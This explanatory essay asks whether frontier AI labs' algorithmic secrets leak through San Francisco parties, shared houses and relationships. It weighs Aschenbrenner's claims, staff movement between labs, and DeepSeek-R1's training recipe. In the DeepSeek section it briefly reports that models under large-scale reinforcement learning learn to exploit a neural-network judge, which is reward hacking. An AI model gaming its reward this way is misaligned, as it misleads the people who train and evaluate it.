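# Do frontier AI secrets circulate at San Francisco parties and shared houses?

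## What secrets do AI labs have, and why might social life carry them?

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and each keeps some of its methods confidential. Many of the people who know those methods work in or near San Francisco, where they may meet employees of rival labs at parties, live with them or date them. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that the labs' key technical secrets were easy to obtain at San Francisco parties. Whether this could be right depends partly on what kind of secrets the labs have and on how the people who know them live and work.

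### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A lab builds a frontier model in stages. In pre-training, it feeds a neural network an enormous amount of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers until the network predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The lab then fine-tunes the network. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the network's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind of answers they prefer.

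This process produces numbers called model weights. RAND, an American research organisation, describes them as the learnable parameters that encode a model's core capabilities. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner called a model "just a large file of numbers on a server". A thief has to copy that file, because nobody can memorise billions of numbers. A party is therefore of little use for stealing weights, except as a place to meet someone whose password gives access to them.

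Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods or findings that make models better or cheaper to train, and a person can remember many of them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call them "insights" in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and find them at every stage of a model's life, from designing the network and cleaning the training data to making the finished model answer faster. They cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing a language model needs for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year ahead needs roughly a third as much computing as its rivals to reach the same performance.

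OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes part of a secret method for predicting how well a very large model will turn out before a lab pays to train it. OpenAI's researchers trained small models with up to 10,000 times less computing than GPT-4 and measured the loss of each, which is its error in predicting text. They then fitted a curve, L(C) = aC^b + c, where L is the loss, C the amount of computing and c the error that no amount of computing removes, and used it to forecast GPT-4's final loss accurately. OpenAI published the form of the equation but not the training method that made small runs reliable guides to a large one. The equation is the high-level idea, the part of a method that fits in a sentence or two. The unpublished part consists of implementation details, which are the settings, data choices and fixes that make an idea work at scale.

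Model weights mostly sit in data centres, whereas an algorithmic secret can be "just a couple lines of code", as Thiergart (2025) said in the conference talk *Security*. She thought such secrets were much harder to guard than weights. One reason is that the same method usually exists in several forms at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a training recipe that exists as code, as an internal document and as knowledge in its developers' heads. A lab can secure the code and the document, and the recipe can still get out through the developers. When more employees need a method for their daily work, more people can let it slip.

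Some of these secrets are too big to pass on by word of mouth. A complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, though a tuning trick may take only a few sentences to explain. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues saw no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect. Participants in their workshop, held in San Francisco in May 2025, thought that even an idea as important as the Transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, could leak in a casual conversation at a party. This was the judgement of a group of 20 experts, half of whom contributed remotely, and not a record of an actual leak.

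### The end of open publication

Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017 in "Attention Is All You Need", so competitors could learn it without a leak. The T in ChatGPT stands for Transformer (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). In 2022 DeepMind published the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for dividing a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more training text. OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future.

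The clearest break with open publication came in March 2023, when OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method from its technical report. It cited both competition and safety, whereas its charter had mentioned only safety and security as reasons to publish less. In *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’* (Kahn, 2023), Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, put competition first when asked about the secrecy ("it is simply a competitive environment"). He described safety mainly as a reason that would become more important as models became more capable.

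Google DeepMind also made it harder for its researchers to publish, the Financial Times reported in April 2025, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," as quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing, according to Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026). Anthropic also still publishes a good deal, which it describes in *Core Views on AI Safety* as "safety-oriented research".

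A competitor that would once have read about a new method in a paper now has to work it out independently, infer it from the behaviour of a released model, hire somebody who knows it, or hear about it. Timing matters as much as content. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that some innovations give a lab an advantage for only weeks and others for years, and DeepMind evidently considers a six-month publication delay worth the annoyance to its own scientists. A leak can therefore help a rival even if the rival would eventually have found the same thing itself.

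The new rules also changed what employers expected of their staff. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former DeepMind engineer told Nolan. Academic researchers build careers on explaining their work to colleagues elsewhere. Some of those who joined the labs probably kept the habit when their employers stopped publishing, which is a reason to look for careless talk but doesn't prove that it happens.

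### A small workforce that changes employers often

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. Google is based in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, both close enough for employees to spend an evening in the city. DeepMind is based in London but also has researchers in the Bay Area. Former lab employees have founded smaller companies there too, such as Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab.

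The number of people involved is small for an industry of this size. Zeki Data, a British data company whose analysis Nolan reports, counted 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten AI companies in August 2026. The count is worldwide, leaves out managers and executives, and may be too low because it draws on public information. Only a fraction of these people would know a lab's most valuable methods. According to Axios, companies place "extraordinary value" on "a tiny number of humans" who can direct AI research, though it gives no figure. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* describes the frontier companies as a single, tightly connected ecosystem that hires from the same small pool.

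People in that pool move often. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, calculated what share of the labs' hires were still there two years later. The share was 80% at Anthropic. Fortune (2025) gives the same report's figures for DeepMind, 78%, and OpenAI, 67%, which means about a third of OpenAI's hires had left within two years.

Many of those who leave go to a direct competitor. Zeki found that 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to three rivals: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. DeepMind hired about two people for each one it lost in the third quarter of 2026, down from roughly twelve in the second quarter of 2023. Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost in 2025. These ratios are a poor guide to loyalty, since a fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if many people leave, and Anthropic's research and engineering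 staff has grown by about 152% a year.

The most senior people also move between labs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper and co-lead of Google's Gemini models, left for OpenAI. Two days after his move was announced, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, left that company the same summer, and Axios cites a report that she was returning to OpenAI.

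Job moves between labs make it harder to tell whether secrets spread at parties. Someone who changes jobs takes along what Axios describes as judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments. Much of that is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot easily write down or explain. A new hire can apply it at work every day for years, which a dinner guest cannot do. So when two labs use similar methods, an ordinary hire may explain it as well as a careless remark. But the same moves also create friendships through which secrets could travel. A researcher who leaves OpenAI for Anthropic does not usually stop seeing former colleagues, so each departure can add a few cross-lab ties, meaning friendships, shared homes, romances or family links between people at competing labs.

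### Parties, shared homes and close relationships

Social leakage is the passing of a lab's confidential methods through private conversation. Three settings come up again and again in discussions of it.

Parties bring together many people who know one another slightly. Conversations are short and the room is often noisy, so a listener who hears part of an idea may have no chance to ask about the rest.

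People who share a home see each other daily. San Francisco has many group houses, which several unrelated adults share, and some are hacker houses, whose residents also build companies there. Morris (2023), in *Silicon Valley is old news. Welcome to ‘Cerebral Valley’*, described a cluster of these in the Hayes Valley district, including one with 21 bedrooms. The article is mostly about start-ups, so it tells us little about who lives with OpenAI employees. Besides talking with each other, housemates can overhear work calls and see screens, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that seeing a screen is enough to reveal some insights.

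Couples, siblings and old friends can have the longest and most trusting conversations, and can return to a subject over months. These relationships are also the hardest to study, because outsiders rarely learn what two people say to each other in private.

Within any of these settings, people can disclose a secret for different reasons. Some do it by accident, as when an engineer complains about a failed training run and a listener from another lab works out what the run was for. Friends may also share information deliberately, as a favour or in return for something, even though both know it is confidential. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count this as unauthorised transfer under their definition, even if the speaker had every right to know the method. A speaker may also disclose a secret to a spy, who hides the purpose of the conversation. The spying techniques that Brass-Gershovich and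 colleagues list include bribery, extortion, seduction, placing candidates in jobs, and elicitation, in which the collector steers an apparently innocent conversation towards the wanted facts.

Training may make people less careless, and a need-to-know rule, which gives information only to those whose work requires it, reduces what any one employee has to tell. Neither will stop a researcher who knows a secret and has decided to share it with a friend. The RAND workshop participants ranked human intelligence (gathering secrets from people) as the threat that worried them most, and they included employees' casual conversations among the major risks. Their ranking reflects the concerns of security experts and doesn't measure how often any of these things occurs.

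It also matters who hears the secret. A rival American lab has the chips, data and engineers to use a new method almost at once, and its employees go to the same parties. The first lab loses commercially, but whether society also loses is disputed, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge, because wider use of a method can do good as well as harm. A foreign state may have fewer advanced chips, and a stolen training recipe is of little use without enough chips to run it. But states have resources that a friend at a rival lab does not. In the RAND framework, a standard operation by a leading intelligence service is assumed to involve about 100 specialists, a year of work and a budget of up to $10 million. Such an organisation could send someone to parties, but it could also break into a laptop or recruit an employee.

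Leaks between competitors may make foreign spying easier, since a method that has spread to four labs gives a spy four sets of employees to approach. But evidence of either kind of leak does not establish the other. An employee's conviction for sending files to China, for example, would not show that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic compare training methods over dinner.

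## What exactly did "Situational Awareness" claim?

Aschenbrenner's remark about parties comes from *Lock Down the Labs*, the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*. The chapter is mainly about espionage by the Chinese government. He argues that American labs guard their most valuable knowledge so badly that China will get it, and he thinks loose talk at parties is one of several ways this could happen.

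### The lines about parties

In the best-known line, near the start of the chapter, Aschenbrenner writes that anyone who wants the labs' secrets doesn't need a spying operation and can "just go to any SF party or look through the office windows". Later, in a paragraph about how poor security is, he writes, "People gabber at parties in SF." He ends that paragraph by mentioning many articles, and "rumors flying around SF", that purport to give extensive details of the labs' advances.

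Some of these lines are stronger claims than others. Few readers would take "any SF party" literally, but Aschenbrenner does mean that important secrets are easy to pick up socially. He writes that people "gabber" but doesn't say what they give away. By using the word "purporting" for the articles and rumours, he leaves open whether they are accurate. A reader could accept that San Francisco is full of gossip about AI labs and still doubt that a competitor could use any of it.

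Aschenbrenner clearly meant valuable secrets. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He thought the labs would soon run out of internet text to train on, which he called the data wall, and that they were already working on ways past it. These included self-play, in which a model improves by competing with itself, and synthetic data, which is training material made by AI models. He compared such breakthroughs to blueprints.

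Aschenbrenner doesn't say who is listening at these parties. The guests most likely to understand a training method work for other American labs, so if the secrets were available at any party, American rivals would probably have them first. Aschenbrenner's next paragraph, however, is about secrets reaching the Chinese Communist Party, and in a footnote he jokes that the labs share their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones.

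### The argument, and how well he supports it

Aschenbrenner began with what the secrets are worth. He estimated that better algorithms multiply the effectiveness of computing by about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year, which compounds to tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they kept their methods to themselves, so he thought the secrets were worth as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in computing. By comparison, he thought US export controls on Nvidia chips perhaps tripled what Chinese labs pay for computing.

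Aschenbrenner's growth rate is close to the RAND report's estimate of about 2.8 times a year. But that estimate covers the whole field, in years when labs still published many of their best ideas. We can't infer from it how far ahead American labs would be if they stopped leaking, and on that point he relies mostly on his own expectation. He defended it on the day the essays came out, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel replied that several inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time, and doubted that the lead would be two years. Aschenbrenner answered that even six months would make a huge difference.

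He also argues that the labs need to protect algorithmic secrets years before they need the same protection for model weights. A thief who took GPT-4's weights in 2024 would have had a model that was soon out of date, but a new training method could improve every model built afterwards.

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that thousands of people across the labs have access to the most important secrets, and that the labs do almost no background checks and hardly separate their teams. He cites no source for this, though he had recently worked at OpenAI. He told Patel that many lab employees don't look at what other teams are doing, "but you kind of can". If so, a lab employee at a party might know a good deal about projects other than their own.

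From this he concludes that the labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese government "in the next 12-24 months", or between June 2025 and June 2026. He bases this date on his expectation that the breakthroughs would come in that period and his judgement that security would not improve in time, not on a calculation. His confidence varies within the chapter. In one place he writes that "we will leak" the breakthroughs, and in another that "we may well" supply them to China unless security improves.

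The conclusion doesn't depend on parties, because secrets could also leak in other ways. Aschenbrenner mentions internet services that are easy to hack, and suggests that a Chinese lab could offer an employee $100 million to change sides.

### What evidence he had

The chapter gives no example of a secret being shared at a party. Aschenbrenner names no event, speaker or method, and doesn't say whether he heard such talk himself. His evidence is about other security problems. He cites a Google employee accused of stealing files of AI code for use in China, and Google DeepMind's rating of its own security as level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4, which measures how well model weights are protected. He also lists many famous hacks to show what intelligence services can do.

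His story about recruitment has more to do with social life. Friends had told him that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, emailed practically everyone named on Google's paper about its Gemini models and offered them very senior jobs. Patel told the same story in the interview and credited it to "mutual friends we have at Google". Aschenbrenner replied, "That's how the secrets go over." The emails were hiring rather than gossip, but the story about them apparently passed from Google employees through friends to Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Patel, a podcaster. So some inside information about Google traveled socially, although news of a recruiting offer is much less valuable to a competitor than a training method.

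The interview has more about parties, though still no example of a leak. Aschenbrenner told Patel that people at San Francisco parties talk about AGI and always assume that private labs will build it. People can discuss strategy like this without giving away a secret. Later he began, "People gather at parties and… you know this", and left the sentence unfinished. He then complained that nobody had really stood up in front of these people, explained how much their work mattered to national security and told them not to talk about the secrets. He seems to have meant that people were careless, and to have expected Patel to recognise it.

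Patel's experience offers a little support. He said he had learned a lot about AI at dinners before his interviews, where Aschenbrenner, the AI researcher Sholto Douglas and a few others helped him work out what to ask. Outsiders can evidently learn a good deal from people inside the labs over a meal, but nothing Patel said suggests that anyone told him anything confidential.

The lack of examples is a weaker objection than it may seem. To prove his point, Aschenbrenner would have had to describe a secret that somebody let slip, which would have spread it further and might have identified the speaker. He may have left examples out for that reason, or he may have exaggerated and had none to give. Readers can't tell which from the chapter alone.

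### Why he thought the secrets could be kept

Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that "these secrets are defensible", because probably only dozens of people at a lab need the key implementation details of any one breakthrough, though more may need the high-level idea. A lab could vet and closely monitor those dozens and keep the details from everyone else. His complaint is therefore largely that thousands of people can, he says, get at secrets that only a few need.

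He supported this with the example of quantitative trading firms, which use mathematical models to buy and sell. Several people had told him they could destroy their firm's advantage by talking to a competitor for an hour, and he thought many AI secrets were just as quick to pass on. Yet he told Patel that the trading firms often keep their advantage for years or even decades.

The comparison with trading firms also counts against the remark about parties. Traders presumably have friends at rival firms too, so a secret doesn't leak just because someone could explain it over dinner. If AI secrets do leak that way, AI labs must differ from trading firms in some other respect, such as the contracts, the penalties or what employees think is normal. One plausible difference is that AI researchers were publishing their methods until recently. Aschenbrenner doesn't explain how trading firms keep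 their secrets.

Aschenbrenner's historical example of such a change is from 1940, when the physicist Leo Szilard asked Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite might work in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper at the idea but eventually agreed. German scientists had mismeasured graphite and, with no published figure to check against, turned to heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner takes this to show how much one withheld result can matter, even when scientists dislike secrecy. But the example concerns a scientific paper, so we can learn little from it about whether physicists kept quiet among friends.

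He thinks private companies could match the security of the best trading firms on their own, but would need government help to withstand a determined Chinese effort. Researchers would then work in rooms built for handling classified information, go through security clearance and have much less freedom to leave their jobs. He accepts that security might slow a lab down by 10%, but argues that this would be better than losing the whole lead. Few of these measures are aimed at parties in particular, though they would leave fewer people with secrets to reveal there.

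### Where roommates and couples come in

In *Lock Down the Labs* and his interview with Patel, Aschenbrenner didn't make the stronger claim some people do, that secrets pass between rival researchers who live together or date. The nearest he comes in the chapter is a list of what intelligence services do, which includes "seducing, cajoling, or threatening employees". He means seduction by spies, not romance between researchers at competing labs. In the interview he also mentioned researchers' families, but as people a foreign state might threaten.

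He did describe a very small social world, telling Patel that "the same few people at the parties" were running the models at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. That description could easily be extended to shared homes and relationships, but it is unclear who first did so, or when.

Aschenbrenner himself has since become an obvious example of such ties. In a Fortune profile, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, Goldman (2025) reported that Aschenbrenner used to share a home with Douglas, who now works at Anthropic and had discussed the essays with him. A spokesperson for Aschenbrenner's company told Goldman that Aschenbrenner was engaged to Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He and Balwit had worked at the same charity before he joined OpenAI.

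Goldman doesn't suggest that anyone shared confidential methods through either relationship. She doesn't say when the two men lived together, so they may not have worked for competing labs at the time. By the time of the profile, Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI and was running an investment fund. The ties show that social circles overlap across companies, which few people would dispute.

Holding Aschenbrenner to the stronger version would be unfair. He could still be right about parties even if housemates kept their employers' secrets perfectly, and a leak between housemates would not show that a stranger could learn the same thing at a party.

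### How readers reacted

In the chapter, Aschenbrenner quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, a prominent figure who already held a similar view. Andreessen's "own assumption" was that the American labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading all their research and code every night. He gave the example of bribing cleaners to plug devices into laptops. This was a guess offered without evidence, and it wasn't about parties.

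The Washington Times (2024) reported similar concerns in the month the essays appeared. Researchers at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises US federal agencies, had met insiders from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other labs, and found that some leading labs had very weak protection against espionage. This supports Aschenbrenner's general complaint about security, but the two accounts may not be fully independent, since both draw on what people inside the labs thought of their employers.

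Most of the reactions Goldman collected were to the essays as a whole. An AI governance specialist told her that Aschenbrenner had taken what was "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs" and packaged it well. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, expected someone in national security to read the essays and decide to act. Policymakers and security officials did pass them around. A former OpenAI researcher credited Aschenbrenner with sensing what powerful people wanted to hear, including that AI security needed more attention, "even if the details were wrong".

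Some critics objected to the essays' possible effects. *Against Aschenbrenner*, posted on an effective altruism forum, calls the essays "a dangerous narrative of national securitisation". Securitisation here means presenting something as a threat to the nation so that extraordinary measures seem justified. On this view, describing a race with China makes one more likely. Several people in AI safety circles told Goldman something similar, and some thought Aschenbrenner had sold out. These critics could still agree that lab security was poor, and their objection isn't evidence about whether anyone was giving away secrets at parties.

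An OpenAI spokesperson answered more directly, saying the company disagreed with many of Aschenbrenner's claims about its security. One would expect a general denial like this from a company whether or not the claims were true.

### What Aschenbrenner was in a position to know

Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in 2023 and spent about a year there on a team looking for ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Before the essays came out, he wrote an internal memo calling the company's protection against foreign theft "egregiously insufficient". This makes him a useful witness on how OpenAI treated its secrets in 2023 and early 2024. He also lived in San Francisco and knew researchers at other labs, but he had not worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, so what he wrote about their staff and controls must rest largely on what others told him or had published.

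OpenAI had fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he disputes its account. He might have wanted to show that the warnings in his memo had been right. But he told Patel that he had turned down equity worth close to $1 million because he didn't want to sign the agreement that came with it, which makes it hard to explain his criticism by money alone.

Aschenbrenner has also been accused of giving away information at a party himself. Several researchers told Goldman that at a holiday party he told Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI company Scale AI, how many GPUs (the chips that train AI models) OpenAI had. Two people said they overheard the remark. Spokespeople for both men denied it, and Aschenbrenner's called the account "entirely false". If the witnesses are right, at least one sensitive fact came out in casual conversation. But the number of chips is not an algorithmic secret,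 and knowing it would not help a rival train a model more efficiently.

Aschenbrenner also had a financial interest in how people saw AI. When the essays came out, he was starting an investment firm to bet on the arrival of AGI, with money from the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross and from Stripe's founders, Patrick and John Collison. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion, and almost all his own wealth was in it. Its disclosed holdings in June 2025 included chip makers and a power company, which gain when businesses and governments spend heavily on AI. He therefore profits if investors believe that AI will soon be enormously powerful, but it is less clear how he would gain if they believed that researchers talk too much at parties.

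## How much of an AI method can be passed on in a conversation?

In their June 2024 interview, Patel asked Aschenbrenner what a thief would be copying if he stole whatever new method would get the labs past the data wall: "can I literally write it down on the back of a napkin?" If so, Patel couldn't see why Chinese researchers wouldn't think of it themselves. But if the method depended on the intuition of an exceptional researcher, such as Alec Radford, there would be nothing to write down, and a rival would have to hire Radford.

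Aschenbrenner described a few layers of knowledge. The top layer is the high-level idea, such as pre-training on the entire internet, which he called "very quick to communicate". The next layer is the implementation details ("a lot of details that matter"), and the bottom layer is the engineering skill that makes very large training runs work, which he likened to tacit knowledge.

Aschenbrenner expected Chinese labs to acquire the engineering skill without help, because he saw it as tedious work that they would eventually get through. Patel asked why they could do that but not find the new method. "I don't know," Aschenbrenner said, and told the story of the German physicists who gave up on graphite. The story suggests that people can also pass on the news that an approach works. Fermi needed skill and equipment to make his measurements, but hearing that graphite worked might have been enough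 to make the Germans try it again.

The high-level idea that Aschenbrenner wanted to protect was hardly secret by then. Earlier in the same interview, he had said that labs might use reinforcement learning to teach models to plan, notice their own mistakes and think for much longer. He said everyone was working on self-play reinforcement learning. He guessed it would take six months to three years to get models thinking this way, because so many details had to be right. Hearing which version of the idea had worked might have helped a researcher at a party much more than hearing the idea again.

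### Sorting the DeepSeek-R1 recipe

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, later published a method of roughly this kind in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in enough detail to sort it into layers. DeepSeek took a model it had already trained and gave it maths, coding and logic problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and earned a reward for being correct and for using the required format. DeepSeek gave it no examples of human reasoning to copy. The resulting model, R1-Zero, solved 77.9% of the problems in a 2024 American maths competition on a single attempt, up from 15.6% before this training.

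The learning algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write 16 answers to each question and compares their rewards. Each answer gets an advantage A = (r − mean) / sd, where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation (sd) are those of all 16 rewards. If four answers are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the model more likely to write answers with a positive advantage. The clip ratio setting limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

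A researcher could explain all of this over a drink. One sentence would be enough for a listener who had read the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, because they would recall the mathematics from the name alone. Experts share so much background that they can learn far more from a short remark than other listeners can.

| Layer | Examples from DeepSeek's method | What a listener could use |
|---|---|---|
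| High-level idea | Reinforcement learning on checkable answers, without human examples to begin with; comparing each answer with others to the same question | Nearly all of it |
| Implementation details | 32 questions per training step; a learning rate of 0.000003; a limit on answer length that doubled to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 steps; the order of the training stages | Individual settings and warnings, but not the training data |
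| Tacit knowledge | Keeping the training software running at scale; noticing early that a run is failing; choosing new settings for a different model | Very little, unless the two people work together |

The examples of tacit knowledge are an inference, since by definition a paper can't fully record it. The implementation details are on record, and some would be much easier to pass on than others. Few people would remember a page of settings from a party, though a friend could message them afterwards. A warning that fits in one sentence is easier to remember. For example, DeepSeek's researchers avoided using a neural network to judge the model's reasoning because they had found that a model in large-scale training learns to exploit such a judge, a problem called reward hacking. Knowing this could save a rival from a failed training run.

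The researchers also reported that the clip ratio played "a crucial role". Setting it too low kept the model from learning from many of its tokens, and setting it too high could make training unstable. They used 10 when training R1, the more polished successor to R1-Zero. That number is easy to mention at a party, but researchers commonly use values well below 1, so a listener might assume they had misheard. The listener would also have no way of knowing whether 10 suited their own lab's model.

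R1 needed more training stages than R1-Zero, whose output mixed English with Chinese and was hard to read. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand conversational examples and then applied reinforcement learning. It then fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1. In a second round of reinforcement learning, other neural networks scored the answers for helpfulness and safety. According to the survey, this was feasible only because the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. DeepSeek used those scores only in the last 400 of the round's 1,700 steps, since using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

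Someone who knew the project could explain this sequence, and the reasons for it, in well under an hour. They couldn't pass on the 800,000 training samples in a conversation, so the listener's lab would have to produce its own. The lab would also need a strong model to start from, which rival frontier labs have but most start-ups don't.

A copied detail may not suit the lab that copies it. Patel pointed out that US export controls leave Chinese labs with different chips, so they would probably have to rewrite stolen code. He also retold a story from the historian Richard Rhodes about the Soviet bomb project. Its leading scientist thought the American design was flawed and wanted to build a better one, but Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, made him copy it. On that account, the Soviet scientists would have done better with less detail about the American design, as long as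 they knew that a bomb was possible.

### Secrets that are "a few lines of code"

In a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said, "There are $100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He was asking for more government help against Chinese industrial espionage, and added that people were surely trying to steal such secrets and "may be succeeding".

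Amodei didn't name a secret or explain the $100 million, but the figure is believable. He said in the same interview that training a model was beginning to cost billions of dollars. If a small change to the code makes a $1 billion training run 10% cheaper, it saves $100 million. The formula for the advantage in GRPO, for example, takes a line or two of code. Finding such a change may take months of experiments, but someone who knows it can describe it in a minute.

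Thiergart made a similar remark about "a couple lines of code" two months after Amodei, so she may have been repeating a phrase already going around. She also said that stolen algorithmic secrets expose a lab to better-informed sabotage. An attacker could therefore benefit from a secret without the chips to use it.

Amodei qualified his remark about $100 million secrets in August 2025, when John Collison, one of the investors behind Aschenbrenner's fund, asked him about it on Collison's podcast, Cheeky Pint. Amodei said that some secrets were like that, but that "know-how and ability to build complex objects" mattered more as the field matured. Other labs tended to discover a simple idea, such as a change to one element of the Transformer, on their own or hear of it before long. Methods that were hard to engineer were "more difficult to leak", he said, because the knowledge was more collective.

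Amodei had reason to emphasise different things to these two audiences. At the think tank he wanted the government to treat theft as a serious threat, while Collison had asked how an AI company could keep a commercial lead. The two statements are compatible, and he told Collison that "there's still leakage", but didn't say how it happened.

Amodei disagrees with Aschenbrenner about tacit knowledge. Aschenbrenner expected competitors to work out the engineering for themselves, so he thought a lab had to protect the idea and its details. Amodei considers hard engineering much easier to protect than a simple idea. They may partly have been describing different stages of a method's life. When a lab has just made a breakthrough, a rival may learn a lot from one sentence about what worked. Once every lab knows the idea, the remaining differences are in how well each can carry it out, and gossip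 is much less useful.

In *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, the economists Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022) tested whether personal contact moves knowledge between Silicon Valley firms. They used smartphone location data from 2016 and 2017 to estimate how often workers from different firms were in the same place at the same time, and compared this with how often the firms cited each other's patents. People arrange to meet those they want to learn from, so to isolate the effect of contact, the economists used meetings between workers at neighbouring firms in unrelated industries, which reflect how easily people from two locations run into each other. They estimated that a quarter fewer meetings would reduce citations by about 8%, and their tests suggested that chance meetings mattered. But patents are public, so a citation doesn't show that anyone revealed a secret, and phone locations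 don't show whether two people spoke. Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut had earlier found that knowledge spillovers were specific to certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley, according to AcaWiki's *Localization of knowledge and the mobility of engineers in regional networks*. Part of that could come from engineers changing jobs rather than from gossip.

### Why trading firms keep their secrets

*Situational Awareness* describes trading firms that keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour. Collison similarly told Amodei that Wall Street also had $100 million secrets based on very simple ideas, and that the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies "very successfully locks up its employees". Pay, contracts and the separation of staff most likely explain how these firms keep their secrets.

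Traders probably have a stronger financial reason to keep quiet than AI researchers do. When two firms trade on the same pattern in prices, each takes profit from the other, and the pattern may soon disappear. Traders whose bonuses depend on the pattern would lose money by revealing it. A training method still works just as well for the first lab after a rival copies it. The lab loses some of its lead, but the researcher who talked may never notice any effect. Many lab employees own shares in their employer, and Amodei mentioned the expected value of Anthropic's shares as one reason people stay. But something an employee says at dinner is unlikely to lower the share price noticeably.

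Contracts also differ. Trading firms commonly use non-compete agreements, and may pay departing traders to stay away from competitors for months, while some of what they know goes out of date. California law makes almost all non-competes unenforceable, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco lab and start at another almost immediately, though confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law still apply. But non-competes do little to stop a trader from telling a friend something over dinner, so they can't be the main reason traders don't give secrets away to friends. They mostly limit what people take to their next job, which Amodei also seems to worry about. He called keeping staff one of the most important protections against leaks and said Anthropic had the best retention of any AI company, which fits SignalFire's figures.

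At least one lab has moved closer to the separation Aschenbrenner wanted. Amodei said Anthropic applies a need-to-know rule to its secrets, as intelligence agencies do, while its leaders speak openly with staff about most other things. He was describing his own company, and he didn't say how many people typically know a given secret. Thiergart thinks the extreme compartmentalisation used in secret American government programmes would reduce AI labs' productivity too much.

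The comparison may also make the trading firms look better at keeping secrets than they are. Aschenbrenner spoke to people at firms that still had an advantage to lose. A firm whose best strategy leaked years ago would have stopped making money from it, and nobody would now cite that firm as an example of good secrecy. AI labs, however, rarely need to keep a method secret for decades. A few months may be enough for them to release a better model first.

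Like trading firms, AI labs can limit who knows a secret. But compared with trading firms' employees, AI lab employees lose less by talking and can move to a competitor sooner.

### How the number of insiders changes the risk

Numbers make it easier to judge Aschenbrenner's complaint that thousands of people can get at secrets that only dozens need. As an illustration with an invented rate, suppose that each insider has a 0.1% chance of telling an outsider in any given month, and that one person's decision doesn't affect another's. The chance that at least one of n insiders talks within t months is then 1 − 0.999^(n × t).

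The chance that a secret leaks within a month is about 63% with 1,000 insiders and about 3% with 30. Over a year, the chance with 30 insiders rises to about 30%. A small group can therefore protect a method for the months when it matters most, but is less likely to protect it indefinitely.

The result depends heavily on the 0.1% figure, which nobody has measured. At 0.01%, 1,000 insiders have only about a 10% chance of a leak in a month. The example also assumes that everyone is equally discreet. If just one of the 30 has a 10% chance of talking each month, that person alone creates a 72% chance of a leak within a year. Cutting the number of insiders from 1,000 to 30 therefore helps much less if the most talkative person is still among them.

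People in the same lab also influence one another, so their decisions aren't independent. If sharing with friends at other companies comes to seem normal, many employees may start doing it at about the same time.

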